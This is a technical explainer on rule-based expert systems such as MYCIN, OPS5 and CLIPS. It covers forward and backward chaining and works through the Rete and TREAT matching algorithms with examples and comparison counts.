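# Rule-based expert systems and what they teach about building reliable AI

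## What a rule-based expert system is

A rule-based expert system is a computer program that gives advice or solves problems in a narrow field by applying if-then rules, which its builders write from a human expert's knowledge. Researchers built the early ones in the 1960s and 1970s for chemistry and medicine. Companies adopted them in the 1980s for work such as interpreting measurements from oil wells and checking that computer orders were complete. The name raised expectations that the programs often could not meet. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, took "expert" to mean narrow specialization plus competence. They thought it more useful to ask how well a program did on a specific set of tasks than to argue about where expertise begins.

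An expert system stores its knowledge as a collection of separate statements, which a general program applies to the case. The general program itself contains nothing about tax, medicine, or computers. Ordinary programs also contain knowledge, but it is built into their procedures. A payroll program, for example, contains a lot of knowledge about accounting and tax, but its programmers have built that knowledge into the steps that compute a payslip, so anyone who wanted tax advice from the program would have to recode it.

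### The parts and the cycle

A *rule* (called a "production rule" or "production" in older literature) pairs conditions with actions. The conditions are patterns over facts, and the actions change the facts or produce output. The full set of rules in a system is its *rule base*. A *fact* is one structured record about the case at hand, usually a class name followed by attributes and their values. *Working memory* is the collection of all facts currently available to the rules. The *rule engine* is the general program that matches rules against facts and carries out their actions.

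A pattern can match a fact without mentioning everything in it. *OPS5 User's Manual* (Forgy, 1981), which describes a widely used rule language, gives the example of a block with a name, a color, a mass and three dimensions. A pattern for "a red block" matches any red block, whatever its mass. Patterns can also contain variables, and a variable that occurs more than once in a rule must have the same value each time. A pattern that uses one variable for length, width and height therefore matches only cubes.

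Suppose that working memory holds two facts about an order for a desktop computer, F1 having arrived before F2:

```
F1  component: name card-1, type graphics-card, watts 300
F2  component: name case-1, type case, size small
```

The rule base has three rules:

```
Rule 1  IF    a component is a graphics-card drawing over 200 watts
        THEN  add  requirement: part large-power-supply

Rule 2  IF    there is a requirement for a large-power-supply
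        AND   a component is a case of size small
        THEN  add  requirement: part extra-fan

Rule 3  IF    a component is a case of size small
        THEN  add  shipping: box small
```

The engine repeats three steps: match, choose and act. In the match step, it finds every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy. A rule together with the particular facts that satisfy it is an *activation*, and the list of activations waiting to run is the *agenda*. (Older papers, including *Rete* (Forgy, 1982), call an activation an "instantiation" and the agenda the "conflict set".) The engine then chooses one activation, carries out its actions, and matches again because the facts have changed. The policy for choosing is called *conflict resolution*. OPS5 chooses the activation that involves the newest facts, breaks ties in favor of the rule with more specific conditions, and picks arbitrarily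 if a tie remains. The example runs as follows under that policy.

| Cycle | Agenda | Chosen | Fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 with F1; Rule 3 with F2 | Rule 3 with F2 | F3, shipping: box small |
| 2 | Rule 1 with F1 | Rule 1 with F1 | F4, requirement: part large-power-supply |
| 3 | Rule 2 with F4 and F2 | Rule 2 with F4 and F2 | F5, requirement: part extra-fan |
| 4 | empty | none, so the engine stops | |

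The conditions of Rule 3 still hold in cycle 2, but the rule does not run again because OPS5 discards an activation once it has run. Earlier systems lacked this safeguard, and Forgy notes that they could run one rule on the same data forever.

The order of the choices makes no difference here because the rules only add facts. If Rule 2 instead replaced the small case with a large one, order would matter a great deal, because Rule 3 would already have picked a small box. If Rules 1 and 2 had run first, the small case would have been gone, and Rule 3's activation would have been removed from the agenda before it could run. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, describe a family of psychological simulations in which some programs behave very differently even though they differ only in having two rules swapped.

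The rules in the example interact only through working memory and never call each other. Rule 1 leads to Rule 2 because it adds a fact that Rule 2 matches, and any other rule could have matched that fact too. Davis and King regard this indirect channel as perhaps the most fundamental property of rule-based systems. It lets a program respond to any change in the facts, but the program must repeatedly match rules against facts, and the Rete algorithm reduces that work.

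### Forward and backward chaining

The run in the table uses *forward chaining*, which reasons from known facts to whatever the rules conclude from them. *Backward chaining* starts with a question and works back to the facts that would answer it. Suppose the engine has the same three rules, an empty working memory, and the question of whether the order needs an extra fan. It looks for rules that conclude something about fans and finds Rule 2. The first condition of Rule 2 is that the order needs a large power supply, so the engine looks for a rule that concludes this and finds Rule 1. Rule 1 has a condition about graphics cards, and no rule concludes anything about those, so the engine asks the user. If the answer is no, it stops. If the answer is yes, it goes on to ask about the case. It never tries Rule 3, because shipping boxes have no bearing on fans.

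*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* points out that the logic is the same in both directions but the behavior is quite different. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, chained backward, and its designers had to decide when it should reason and when it should ask. According to *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975), MYCIN normally tried its rules first and asked the physician only if they failed to give an answer. For laboratory results, which a physician often has on hand, it asked first. When a rule depended on whether an organism was *E. coli*, MYCIN tried to identify the organism rather than test only for *E. coli*. This caused some unnecessary work, but it kept questions on one topic together, which made the consultation easier to follow. Before pursuing a rule's unknown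 conditions, MYCIN also checked whether any of the known ones was false. In the computer example, a user who had already mentioned a large case would not be asked about the graphics card.

Forward chaining suits tasks where most of the facts arrive at the start and the program must build something from them or react to them. R1, the configuration program that Digital Equipment Corporation used, began with a customer's purchase order and worked toward a complete set of parts. Backward chaining suits diagnosis, where the questions are clear in advance and getting each fact may require a laboratory test or take a minute of a doctor's time.

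People who built these systems disagreed about whether forward or backward chaining is easier to understand. Davis and King favored backward chaining because it resembles part of how people reason. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, preferred the forward chaining used in DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford chemistry program, arguing that an expert could better predict what a new rule would do. These views differ less than they seem to, because Davis and King were comparing backward chaining with forward systems whose elaborate conflict resolution may explain much of the difficulty they saw.

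Rules suit some fields better than others. Davis and King thought they fitted clinical medicine, with its many loosely related situations, much better than physics, where a few laws cover most of what there is to know. Rules can easily list the sum of every pair of digits, but it is awkward to use them to express the fact that addition gives the same result in either order. Davis and colleagues also found, in their own experience, that a rule with more than about six conditions became unwieldy.

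### Why the designers kept knowledge apart from the engine

The separation came out of trouble with earlier programs. Buchanan recalls that most of the expert systems of 1965 to 1975 started as collections of algorithms and tricks. DENDRAL's first version, written as ordinary procedures, was so inflexible that its builders rewrote the program in rules. The specialized knowledge that distinguishes experts from novices is mostly not in print, so builders could not copy it into a program in bulk. They had to write down a little, run a case, find the errors and try again. Getting an expert's knowledge out and writing it as rules is called *knowledge acquisition*, and it was slow. Buchanan cites an estimate by Donald Michie, who was building his own system, of about two rules a week once errors had been found and corrected.

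They expected the knowledge to grow piece by piece because it was kept in a separate rule base. Davis and colleagues wrote that a new rule could simply be "added to the pot". To require a fan for any card drawing over 400 watts, someone could add a fourth rule to the example without changing the other three. In a conventional program, a new procedure does nothing until a programmer edits some other part to call it. Being able to add rules this way let Edward Shortliffe, who wrote MYCIN at Stanford, quickly show the physicians on the project what followed from the rules they had just stated.

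Proponents of this argument knew it had weaknesses. Rules are independent only if each one states everything it depends on, and Davis and colleagues found that this could make conditions long and awkward. When a task has a fixed sequence of steps, programmers tend to encode the sequence indirectly, through marker facts whose only purpose is to trigger or block a particular rule. Davis and King quote Thomas Moran on his own program of this kind: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track". They also observe that adding a rule is trivial in a backward-chaining system like MYCIN, where rule order is usually unimportant, but can be hard in a forward-chaining system with a complex policy for choosing among activations. The early evidence that rule-based systems were easy to extend came largely from MYCIN at around 200 rules, so it did not automatically apply to systems like R1. Buchanan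 also concluded that the if-then form was not essential, since almost any uniform encoding of many nearly separate items would have worked.

The other main attraction of rule-based systems was that they could explain their advice. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) argued in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* that experts and non-experts alike would more readily accept a program that could do this. A rule engine can record each rule it runs and each question it asks, and that record can serve as the explanation. In the computer example, a user who typed WHY when the program asked about the case would see Rule 2 and a note that the order already needs a large power supply. Typing HOW would trace the reasoning back to Rule 1 and the 300-watt card. MYCIN offered both commands, and a user could repeat WHY to move from the immediate rule to the purpose behind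 it.

Davis and colleagues acknowledged their assumption that showing someone a rule or part of MYCIN's reasoning is a reasonable explanation of what the program did. How well this works depends on how clear the rules are. A few of MYCIN's rules had the form "if A seems likely and B is present, that is more evidence for A". The first condition kept the program from asking about a rare B without good cause, but a physician could not have guessed that from reading the rule.

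The wish for explanations was perhaps their main reason for not relying wholly on statistics. *Statistical learning* means fitting a model's parameters to examples instead of writing its behavior by hand. A programmer picks a general formula, such as a weighted sum of a patient's symptoms, gathers past cases with known diagnoses, and runs a procedure that adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs come close to those diagnoses. A *language model* applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It is a neural network, a formula with many layers of weights, trained on text to read and produce language, and it may have billions of weights. Its makers do not need an expert to spell out rules, but they also have no list of statements that an expert could read and correct. Buchanan complained in 1981 that the statistical programs of his day performed well on many important problems, but that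 replaying their algebra enlightened nobody.

Because of this separation, one engine could in principle also serve many fields. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* describes how Bill van Melle tested this in the fall of 1974. He replaced MYCIN's medical rules with fifteen rules for diagnosing a car horn that would not sound, based on a Pontiac service manual, and the engine ran them. The test was easy because none of the rules involved uncertainty, so much of MYCIN's machinery for weighing evidence went unused. It still revealed medical terms in the engine's code, which occasionally used "organism" to mean "cause". The cleaned-up engine became EMYCIN. By 1979, when van Melle published *A Domain-Independent Production-Rule System for Consultation Programs*, people had used it to build consultation programs in several areas of medicine and one of engineering.

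### From production systems to CLIPS

The mathematician Emil Post proposed production systems in 1943 as a general model of computation. Robert Floyd later applied them to programming languages at Carnegie Mellon, where the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell came across them. In 1972 Newell and Herbert Simon said they had a "strong premonition" that human thought is organized in much the same way, which Davis and King considered an open question. Newell had also talked with Edward Feigenbaum in the 1960s, and Feigenbaum then pressed for using rules in DENDRAL, a program he and Joshua Lederberg had started for working out the structure of organic molecules from mass-spectrometer data.

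MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, starting in 1972. Newell called MYCIN the "granddaddy" of expert systems in his *Foreword* to the Stanford group's book on the project. The group preferred to give DENDRAL that title, but DENDRAL centered on a search through possible molecules, while MYCIN could be seen as purely a body of knowledge.

The work on psychology at Carnegie Mellon led to a family of programming languages. Charles Forgy, John McDermott, Newell and Michael Rychener designed the first OPS language in 1975, and Forgy published the OPS5 manual in 1981. McDermott's group began R1 with Digital in 1978, and the company later ran it in OPS5 under the name XCON. OPS5 finds its activations with Forgy's Rete algorithm. *The Rete Algorithm*, a chapter of the manual for the Java rule engine Jess, describes how the algorithm became the basis for a generation of expert-system tools. One of these tools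 is CLIPS, which NASA developed in the mid-1980s and programmers still use.

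## How the Rete algorithm matches rules to facts

Every cycle of a rule engine begins with the match step, and the obvious way to carry it out is very slow. The engine takes each rule in turn and tries every combination of facts against its conditions. Suppose a warehouse program holds 200 facts about orders and 100 facts about parts, and that 5 of the parts are out of stock. One of its rules joins the two kinds of fact:

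```
Delay rule   IF    an order is for part P
             AND   a part has name P and stock none
             THEN  add  notice: order delayed
```

An engine that pairs every order with every part makes 200 × 100 = 20,000 comparisons for this rule alone. It then carries out one activation, which may change a single fact, and repeats nearly all the comparisons on the next cycle. A third condition, over 100 suppliers, would raise the number of combinations to two million. According to *The Rete Algorithm*, the work per cycle grows as R × F^P for R rules of P conditions each and F facts.

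Forgy reported that some systems spent more than nine tenths of their run time on matching. The OPS5 programs he had in mind typically held several hundred facts, each with between ten and a hundred attributes. Earlier interpreters had tried to save work with an index. Some counted the facts that seemed to match each condition, and examined a rule in full only when none of its counts was zero. This quickly ruled out rules that could not match, but the interpreter still had to check the conditions of every other rule from scratch.

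Forgy's Rete algorithm (*rete* is Latin for "net") does away with this second step. He first described it in a 1974 working paper. A 1977 paper covered some rather complex versions, including ones for parallel computers and ones that put off evaluating conditions for as long as possible. His 1979 doctoral thesis returned to simple, very fast versions, and his 1982 article draws largely on the thesis. In *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, Doorenbos (1995) complained that the article overwhelms readers with the details of one low-level implementation. He wrote a tutorial account, then extended the algorithm to rule bases of 100,000 rules. Weitekamp (2025) writes in *CORGI* that the vast majority of forward-chaining rule systems still use some variant of Rete.

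### The two savings

The first saving comes from storing matches between cycles. For each condition, a Rete matcher keeps a list of the facts that satisfy it. It also keeps the combinations of facts that together satisfy a rule's first two conditions, its first three, and so on. When a fact is added or removed, the matcher updates only the lists that fact affects, so it never has to search working memory. Forgy drew the matcher as a black box, with changes to working memory as input and changes to the agenda as output.

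The second saving comes from sharing tests between rules. Rules in the same rule base often repeat conditions, and a Rete compiler merges all the rules into one network where they can share the same tests. *The Rete Algorithm* gives a small example with two rules, one requiring facts x, y and z and the other requiring only x and y. Compiling them together instead of separately reduces the number of nodes that test single facts from five to three, and the number that combine facts from three to two. The second rule then adds only a node that reports its own matches.

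### The network, node by node

Forgy explained the network with two rules from a program that simplifies algebraic expressions. PlusOx handles expressions of the form 0 + x, and TimeOx handles those of the form 0 × x.

```
PlusOx   IF    a goal has type Simplify and object N
         AND   an expression has name N, arg1 0, op +, arg2 X
         THEN  ...
```

TimeOx   IF    a goal has type Simplify and object N
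         AND   an expression has name N, arg1 0, op *, arg2 X
         THEN  clear the expression's op and arg2
```

The compiler sorts the tests in these conditions into two classes. Some check a single fact, such as whether its class is Expression, its first argument is 0, or its operator is a plus sign. Others compare two facts. Because the variable N occurs in both conditions, the object of the goal must be the same as the name of the expression. The variable X occurs only once in each rule, so it produces no test.

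The compiler first builds a chain of nodes for the single-fact tests of each condition, then links the chains with nodes that compare facts. This is the result for the two rules (the labels are added here):

```
root
   G1  class is Goal?
      G2  type is Simplify?      -> left input of J1, left input of J2
   E1  class is Expression?
      E2  arg1 is 0?
         E3  op is +?            -> right input of J1
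         E4  op is *?            -> right input of J2

J1  object on left = name on right?   -> T1  report PlusOx
J2  object on left = name on right?   -> T2  report TimeOx
```

The *root* receives every change to working memory and passes a copy to each of its successors.

G1 to E4 are *one-input nodes*. Each tests a single feature of a single fact, sends the fact on if it passes, and does nothing if it fails. Most compare an attribute with a constant. A second type compares two attributes of the same fact. The OPS5 pattern for a cube needs nodes of this type because it uses the same variable for length, width and height.

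J1 and J2 are *two-input nodes*, which carry out the joins. Each has a left memory and a right memory, which store what arrives on the corresponding input. A rule with three conditions needs two of these nodes in a row. The first joins facts for conditions one and two, and the second joins those pairs with facts for condition three.

T1 and T2 are *terminal nodes*, one for each rule. Anything that reaches a terminal node has passed every test in its rule, so the node updates the agenda.

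Each of the two rules has five single-fact tests, and sharing reduces the number of one-input nodes from ten to six. J1 and J2 make the same comparison and have the same left input, but they remain separate because their right inputs receive different expressions.

Negated conditions need one more type of two-input node, described below.

### Tokens and the join

The messages that travel through the network are *tokens*, each consisting of a tag, + or −, and a list of one or more facts. A + means the fact or combination of facts has been added, and a − means it has been removed. Both kinds of token follow the same routes and go through the same tests. Only the two-input and terminal nodes treat them differently. A two-input node stores the contents of a + token and deletes the contents of a − token. A terminal node adds an activation to the agenda for a + token and removes one for a − token.

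Stripped of its machine-level detail, the procedure at an ordinary two-input node is short:

```
receive(node, side, tag, item):
    if tag is +:  add item to node.memory[side]
    if tag is -:  delete item from node.memory[side]

    for each other in node.memory[opposite side]:
        if item and other agree on the shared variables:
            combined = left-hand facts followed by right-hand facts
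            for each successor of node:
                send (tag, combined)
```

The new token carries the same tag as the token that just arrived. So when a fact is removed, the node repeats the comparisons it made when the fact was added, finds the same matches, and sends − tokens for exactly the combinations it earlier sent + tokens for.

Suppose working memory is empty and two facts are added in turn. F1 is a goal to simplify Expr17. F2 is the expression Expr17, with first argument 0, operator `*`, and second argument X. Another rule then deletes the goal before TimeOx can run.

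| Token from the root | One-input nodes | Two-input nodes | Agenda afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| +(F1) | Passes G1 and G2; fails E1 | J1 and J2 store F1 on the left; both right memories are empty, so neither makes a comparison | empty |
| +(F2) | Fails G1; passes E1 and E2; fails E3; passes E4 | J2 stores F2 on the right, compares it with F1, finds Expr17 in both, and sends +(F1, F2) to T2 | TimeOx with F1 and F2 |
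| −(F1) | Passes G1 and G2; fails E1 | J1 and J2 delete F1; J2 compares it with F2 and sends −(F1, F2) to T2 | empty |

F2 is still in J2's right memory at the end, so if a new goal to simplify Expr17 arrived, the engine would not need to test the expression again. It would make one comparison at J2 and put TimeOx back on the agenda.

Forgy designed the nodes so that each of these steps would take very few machine operations. He gave every attribute a fixed position in the block of memory that holds a fact. Testing whether an order's status is "pending" then means checking a fixed location, such as location 8, which takes one memory reference however many attributes the order has. Each one-input node fits into a single 32-bit word, and the compiler lays out the network as a list of such words, much like a program in machine code. Two extra instructions represent the branches. One marks where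 a node has a second successor, and the other jumps to a two-input node and records that the token is coming in on the right. PlusOx and TimeOx together compile to fifteen instructions. The interpreter follows one path to its end before going back to the latest branch it skipped, so it can keep the current token on a stack and push one more fact onto it each time a join succeeds.

### Why a modification sends two tokens

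A rule can also change an existing fact. TimeOx does this when it clears the expression's operator and second argument, leaving just 0. The stored matches depend on the old values, so the matcher treats the change as a removal followed by an addition. It sends a − token with the old version of the fact, then a + token with the new one. The − token travels down to J2 and deletes the old F2. The + token passes E1 and E2 because the class and first argument are unchanged, but fails at E3 and E4 because the operator is gone.

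This treatment is simple but has a side effect that surprises programmers. A modified fact counts as a new fact, so any rule that matches it gets a new activation, even if the rule has already run on the old version. OPS5's safeguard against running the same activation twice does not prevent this. In *calling random somehow ends the execution*, a thread on a CLIPS users' forum, Wu (2025) started with a rule that added 1 to a person's energy and, as intended, kept running until Wu halted it. When Wu changed the 1 to a random whole number from −3 to 3, the program soon stopped by itself.

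The cause was a draw of 0, which left the values unchanged. CLIPS originally carried out a modification as a removal and an addition, as Forgy had described, but CLIPS 6.4 does nothing if the new values are the same as the old ones. Working memory therefore didn't change, no new activation was created, and the agenda was empty. CLIPS's support staff confirmed this and defended the new behavior because it lets programmers leave out conditions that only check whether something will change. Wu concluded that writing the removal and the addition separately was less of a burden.

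### Negated conditions

A rule may require that no fact of a certain kind exists. A second warehouse rule might be to phone the customer if an order is for part P and there is no substitute for P. The algorithm cannot check the second condition by storing combinations of matching facts, because the condition holds when there is no substitute to combine with the order.

Forgy's solution was a two-input node that stores a count with each item in its left memory. Here the left memory holds orders and the right memory holds substitutes. An order's count is the number of substitutes that agree with it on P, and the node lets the order through only if the count is 0. Suppose an order for a hinge arrives when there are no substitutes for it. The count is 0, so the node sends a + token and the phone-the-customer rule goes onto the agenda. If a substitute then arrives, the count rises to 1 and the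 node sends a − token that withdraws the activation. Adding a second substitute raises the count to 2, and removing the first lowers it to 1, but the node sends no token for either change. When the second is removed too, the count returns to 0 and the node sends another + token.

A negated node reverses the tags of tokens arriving on its right input, so a + token there can produce a − token below the node. Adding a fact can therefore remove activations from the agenda. In a rule base without negated conditions, this happens only if an action also removes or changes a fact.

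Doorenbos extended the idea to rule out combinations of facts, such as a block that is both red and on top of another block. The network for the forbidden combination becomes a side branch, and its results block the main path just as a single substitute blocks an order. Because these negations can be nested, rules can also express "every". For example, "every red block has a blue block on top of it" becomes "there is no red block without a blue block on top of it".

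### Alpha and beta memories

Most later descriptions use different names for the memories, and the change of name goes with a change in design. In Forgy's network each two-input node keeps its own lists, so the trace above stores F1 twice, once in J1 and once in J2. A condition that appeared in a hundred rules could mean a hundred copies of every fact that satisfied it. Doorenbos describes the arrangement that became common. The facts that pass all the one-input tests for a condition go into a single *alpha memory* at the end of the chain, and every join that needs them reads them there. A *beta memory* holds the combinations that satisfy the first few conditions of a rule together. Forgy's right memories correspond to alpha memories, and his left memories to beta memories. (Doorenbos also uses "token" for a stored combination, whereas Forgy uses it for the message that announces one.)

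A rule's first condition does not fit this scheme neatly because there is nothing earlier to join it to. In Forgy's network, the first join has single facts on its left. Doorenbos puts a dummy node at the top that contains one empty combination, so that every condition, including the first, has a join of the same form. According to its *Architecture Manual* (1992), CLIPS keeps alpha memories in the "pattern network" and beta memories in the joins, but the join for a rule's first condition never uses its beta memory.

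That manual illustrates the design with a rule about points. The first condition matches any point and calls its first coordinate x. The second matches any point whose second coordinate is x. Both conditions use the same alpha memory, because the only test either applies to a single fact is whether it is a point. The point (3, 4) arrives first and produces no activation, because the only point to compare it with is itself. Then (4, 3) arrives and produces two activations, one with each point matching the first condition.

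However, sharing an alpha memory can produce duplicate matches. Suppose the point is (3, 3), which satisfies both conditions by itself. The matcher puts it into the alpha memory and must then send it to both joins. If it sends the point to the upper join first, the point passes down into the lower join's beta memory. The lower join then searches the alpha memory, finds the same point and reports a match. When the matcher sends the new point directly to the lower join, that join searches its beta memory, finds the point again and reports the same match a second time. Doorenbos's remedy is to send the point to lower joins before upper ones. The compiler can set this order when it builds the network, so it adds no work during the run. He notes that the solution in Forgy's thesis worked only when one of the conditions sharing the memory was the first in its rule.

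The stored memories also complicate the claim that someone can improve an expert system just by adding a rule. A new rule needs new nodes, whose memories start out empty even when working memory is full of relevant facts. The Lisp versions of OPS5 let a program add rules while running, but matched them only against facts that arrived afterwards. Doorenbos argues that Rete itself does not impose this limit, contrary to common belief. His procedure shares existing nodes where it can, builds the others from the top down, and fills each new memory from the nodes above it, so the rule applies immediately to existing facts.

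### Counting the comparisons

Most of the matching time goes to joins, as Doorenbos found in his own systems and as earlier work he cites found for OPS5 programs. The single-fact tests can also be slow if a node has many successors. In a program with fifty operators, E2 would have fifty successors, so each expression would go through fifty tests and could pass only one. A hash table (a structure that finds an entry directly from its value) can replace those tests with one lookup. Doorenbos found that, with improvements of this kind, the one-input part of the network took roughly constant time for each change to working memory.

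The Delay rule shows how Rete saves work at a join. The left memory of its two-input node contains all 200 orders. The right memory contains only the 5 parts that are out of stock, because the other 95 failed a one-input test. Filling these memories takes 5 × 200 = 1,000 comparisons, whatever order the facts arrive in, because Rete compares each pair once, when its second member arrives. After that, the number of comparisons depends on what changes. Each row of the table starts from these 200 orders and 5 out-of-stock parts.

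| Change | Tokens that reach the join | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A new order arrives | one + on the left | 5 |
| A customer cancels an order | one − on the left | 5 |
| The price of a part in stock changes | none | 0 |
| A part runs out | one + on the right | 200 |
| A missing part comes back into stock | one − on the right | 200 |
| The price of a missing part changes | one − and one + on the right | 400 |

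A new order requires 5 comparisons instead of about 20,000. Filtering accounts for the drop from 20,000 to 1,000, and storing matches accounts for the drop from 1,000 to 5. An engine that kept nothing between cycles could still pick out the 5 missing parts first and compare only those with the orders, which would take 100 stock checks and 1,000 comparisons. If 100 more orders come in one at a time, Rete makes 500 comparisons in total, while an engine that compared every order with every part again after each arrival would make about 2.5 million.

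When a part runs out, the work is forty times as much as for a new order. The change is a modification, so it sends two tokens. The − token describes the part as still in stock, so it fails the stock test before reaching the join. The + token describes the part as out of stock, so it passes the test, enters the right memory, and must be compared with every order, because any of them might be for that part. If three orders are for that part, three activations go onto the agenda. The work a change requires depends on how many items are stored on the other side of the join.

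The work in the last row of the table is unnecessary for this rule. The price does not affect whether an order is late, but the old and new versions of the fact both pass the stock test, so the join withdraws every match involving the part and then makes them all again. Under the original treatment of modifications, the rule would send the affected customers' delay notices a second time.

One later change reduces the number of comparisons by indexing the memories. If the left memory groups orders by part, the join can look up the few orders for the part that has run out and skip the rest. With 200 orders spread evenly over 100 parts, that means 2 comparisons instead of 200. Doorenbos reports that indexing made matching 1.2 to 3.5 times as fast in several OPS5 programs, and 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast in Soar, a problem-solving system that learns its own rules. An index takes time to maintain,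 and it can reduce sharing, because two rules that could have used one plain list may need it grouped by different variables.

The other change speeds up removals. Forgy's method repeats all the original comparisons to find what to delete. Doorenbos instead gave each fact a list of the stored combinations that end with it, and each combination a list of the longer ones built from it. When a part comes back into stock, the matcher follows these links and deletes what it finds without making any comparisons. Keeping the lists takes extra memory and some time on every addition, but Soar's matcher still ran about 1.3 times as fast after the change.

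With either change, the matcher still uses memory, sometimes a great deal of it, to avoid repeating work. According to Forgy, the method is worthwhile only when the compiler can break the conditions down into a list of features in advance, the facts contain only constants, and, above all, working memory changes slowly. If every cycle updated the priority of all 200 orders, Forgy's original method would send 400 tokens to the left of the join and make 5 comparisons for each, or 2,000 in all. That is twice the 1,000 that an engine with no stored matches would need after picking out the missing parts.

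## What matching costs, and the algorithms after Rete

Rete is fast on most programs, but storing matches does not guarantee speed. Forgy listed Rete's best and worst cases at the end of his 1982 article. In the table, W is the number of facts in working memory, P is the number of rules, and C is the number of conditions in a rule. A 1 means the quantity being measured does not grow.

| Cost | Best case | Worst case |
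|---|---|---|
| Stored matches, as working memory grows | 1 | W^C |
| Stored matches, as the rule base grows | 1 | P |
| Nodes in the network, as the rule base grows | P | P |
| Matching time per activation run, as working memory grows | 1 | W^(2C−1) |
| Matching time per activation run, as the rule base grows | log₂ P | P |

Forgy's thesis describes programs that reach each of these bounds. In the worst case for memory, the matcher stores every combination of facts that a naive engine would try. The worst case for time has an even larger exponent. For example, with W facts and a rule whose three conditions each match every fact, the agenda holds W³ activations, and removing one fact cancels about 3W² of them. If the matcher searches the whole agenda for each cancelled activation, it takes on the order of W⁵ steps, or ten billion for 100 facts.

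### Conditions that share no variable

How close a program comes to the worst case depends largely on how its author writes the conditions. Suppose a warehouse rule requires an order, a truck and a shelf, with no variable linking them, and there are 100 facts of each kind. The first join stores 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, and the second produces 1,000,000 activations. One more truck adds 10,000 activations. Reordering the conditions does not help, because every combination satisfies the rule.

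Most rules do link their conditions, and then the order matters:

```
Dispatch rule   IF    an order is for part P
                AND   a truck is at depot D
                AND   a shelf at depot D holds part P
                THEN  add  job: load the part onto the truck
```

Suppose the 100 orders are for 100 different parts, each on its own shelf, and each of ten depots has ten shelves and ten trucks. Each order then matches one shelf and ten trucks, so the rule has 1,000 activations whatever the sequence of its conditions. As written, the rule joins orders to trucks first. Those two conditions share no variable, so the matcher stores 10,000 pairs and compares each with 100 shelves, making a million comparisons.

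If the author moves the truck condition to the end, the first join compares orders with shelves and keeps only 100 pairs. The second compares those pairs with the trucks, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. An index could reduce the comparisons in either version, but the original version would still build and store its 10,000 pairs.

Putting the trucks last also reduces the number of comparisons needed when a truck moves. A move sends two tokens, and each needs 100 comparisons with the stored pairs. If the truck condition came first, followed by shelf and then order, each token would need 100 comparisons with shelves and then 1,000 with orders for the ten shelves at that depot. The move would take 2,200 comparisons instead of 200.

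Doorenbos describes attempts to speed up matching by joining a rule's conditions in a branching pattern instead of a fixed sequence. Some patterns were faster than the usual sequence and others were much slower, and as of 1995 nobody had an efficient way to find the best one.

A program that learns its own rules can also produce rules that are slow to match. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom studied this in Soar, where a learned rule could reduce the number of steps needed to solve a problem but make the whole run much slower. In the worst case, matching such a rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every input. Doorenbos describes one remedy, which is to restrict how programs represent facts so that the combinations of facts that slow down matching cannot arise. A specialized matcher called Uni-Rete uses this restriction to run much faster than Rete, but only on programs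 that strictly follow it.

### When many facts change at once

When all 200 orders in the Delay example changed in one cycle, Rete made twice as many comparisons as an engine that rematched everything from scratch. The two engines therefore make the same number of comparisons when 100 orders change at once. With Doorenbos's faster method of removal, Rete would make as many comparisons as the other engine only when all 200 changed.

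Typical expert systems changed much less than this. In *TREAT*, Miranker (1987) reported that OPS5 programs averaged 2.5 changes to working memory per cycle. He asked whether Rete was storing too much even at that rate.

### TREAT: storing less and searching again

McDermott, Newell and Moore suggested in 1978 that, for many programs, repeating tests would take less work than maintaining stored combinations. Miranker tested this idea with his TREAT algorithm. It keeps a list of the facts that satisfy each condition, as Rete does, and it keeps the agenda, but not the partial combinations in between.

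When a fact arrives, TREAT starts from that fact, searches the lists for the rule's other conditions, and adds any complete matches to the agenda. When a fact disappears, TREAT deletes the activations that contain it without repeating any joins. It also skips a rule while any of its positive conditions has an empty list. Negated conditions reverse the effects of adding and removing facts, as they do in Rete, so removing a fact can require a search.

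The table compares Rete and TREAT on the Dispatch rule with the trucks last. It counts comparisons between facts or stored pairs, uses Forgy's original removal method for Rete, and assumes that TREAT searches the shelves first.

| Change | Rete | TREAT |
|---|---|---|
| An order arrives | 200 | 200 |
| A customer cancels an order | 200 | 0 |
| A truck arrives | 100 | 1,100 |
| A truck leaves | 100 | 0 |

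TREAT does less work than Rete when orders come and go, but more when trucks do, because it has to recompute which orders match which shelves each time a truck arrives.

Miranker measured this trade-off on five OPS5 programs with between 13 and 884 rules, including one that analyzed data from oil wells and one that turned Dow Jones figures into prose. When TREAT always searched conditions in the order the programmer had written them, it beat Rete on some programs and lost on others. When it started with the condition whose facts had just changed, it made roughly half as many comparisons as Rete on four of the programs. It also made fewer on the fifth, a guide to Manhattan's public transportation with more than 1,100 facts, but the gain was smaller. Miranker counted comparisons instead of measuring run time, which probably favored Rete because the count left out the work of maintaining Rete's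 stored combinations.

Most later comparisons also favored TREAT. In *A performance comparison of the Rete and TREAT algorithms*, Wang and Hanson (1992) simulated rules running over a database and found that TREAT was almost always faster and needed less storage. Nayak, Gupta and Rosenbloom had favored Rete in a 1988 study of Soar. In *Bibliography of TREAT vs. RETE papers*, Miranker calls them the only people ever to do so and invites readers to find the flaw in their paper.

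He also came to think that the choice between TREAT and Rete mattered little. In *TREAT or RETE, neither, LEAPS is best*, he wrote that the computation the two algorithms need grows in the same way and differs by a factor of about 2 to 4, which other implementation decisions can easily outweigh. His work with Bernie Lofaso supports this. *The organization and performance of a TREAT-based production system compiler* (Miranker and Lofaso, 1991) describes a compiler that translated OPS5 programs into machine code that ran about a hundred times as fast as the common Lisp version of OPS5. If the algorithm accounts for a factor of 4 at most, most of that gain came from the compiler.

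### A hundred thousand rules

Doorenbos studied rule bases that neither algorithm was designed for. His thesis used seven test systems written in Soar, none of which was built to test matching. Their tasks included assembling circuit boards, scheduling a windshield factory and classifying radar images. The systems started with between 48 and 1,953 rules, and each learned at least 105,000 more.

With ordinary Rete, every system slowed in proportion to its number of rules. To check that the rules were the cause, Doorenbos recorded 100,000 changes to working memory in each system and replayed them with rule bases of different sizes. The time per change rose about tenfold between 10,000 and 100,000 rules.

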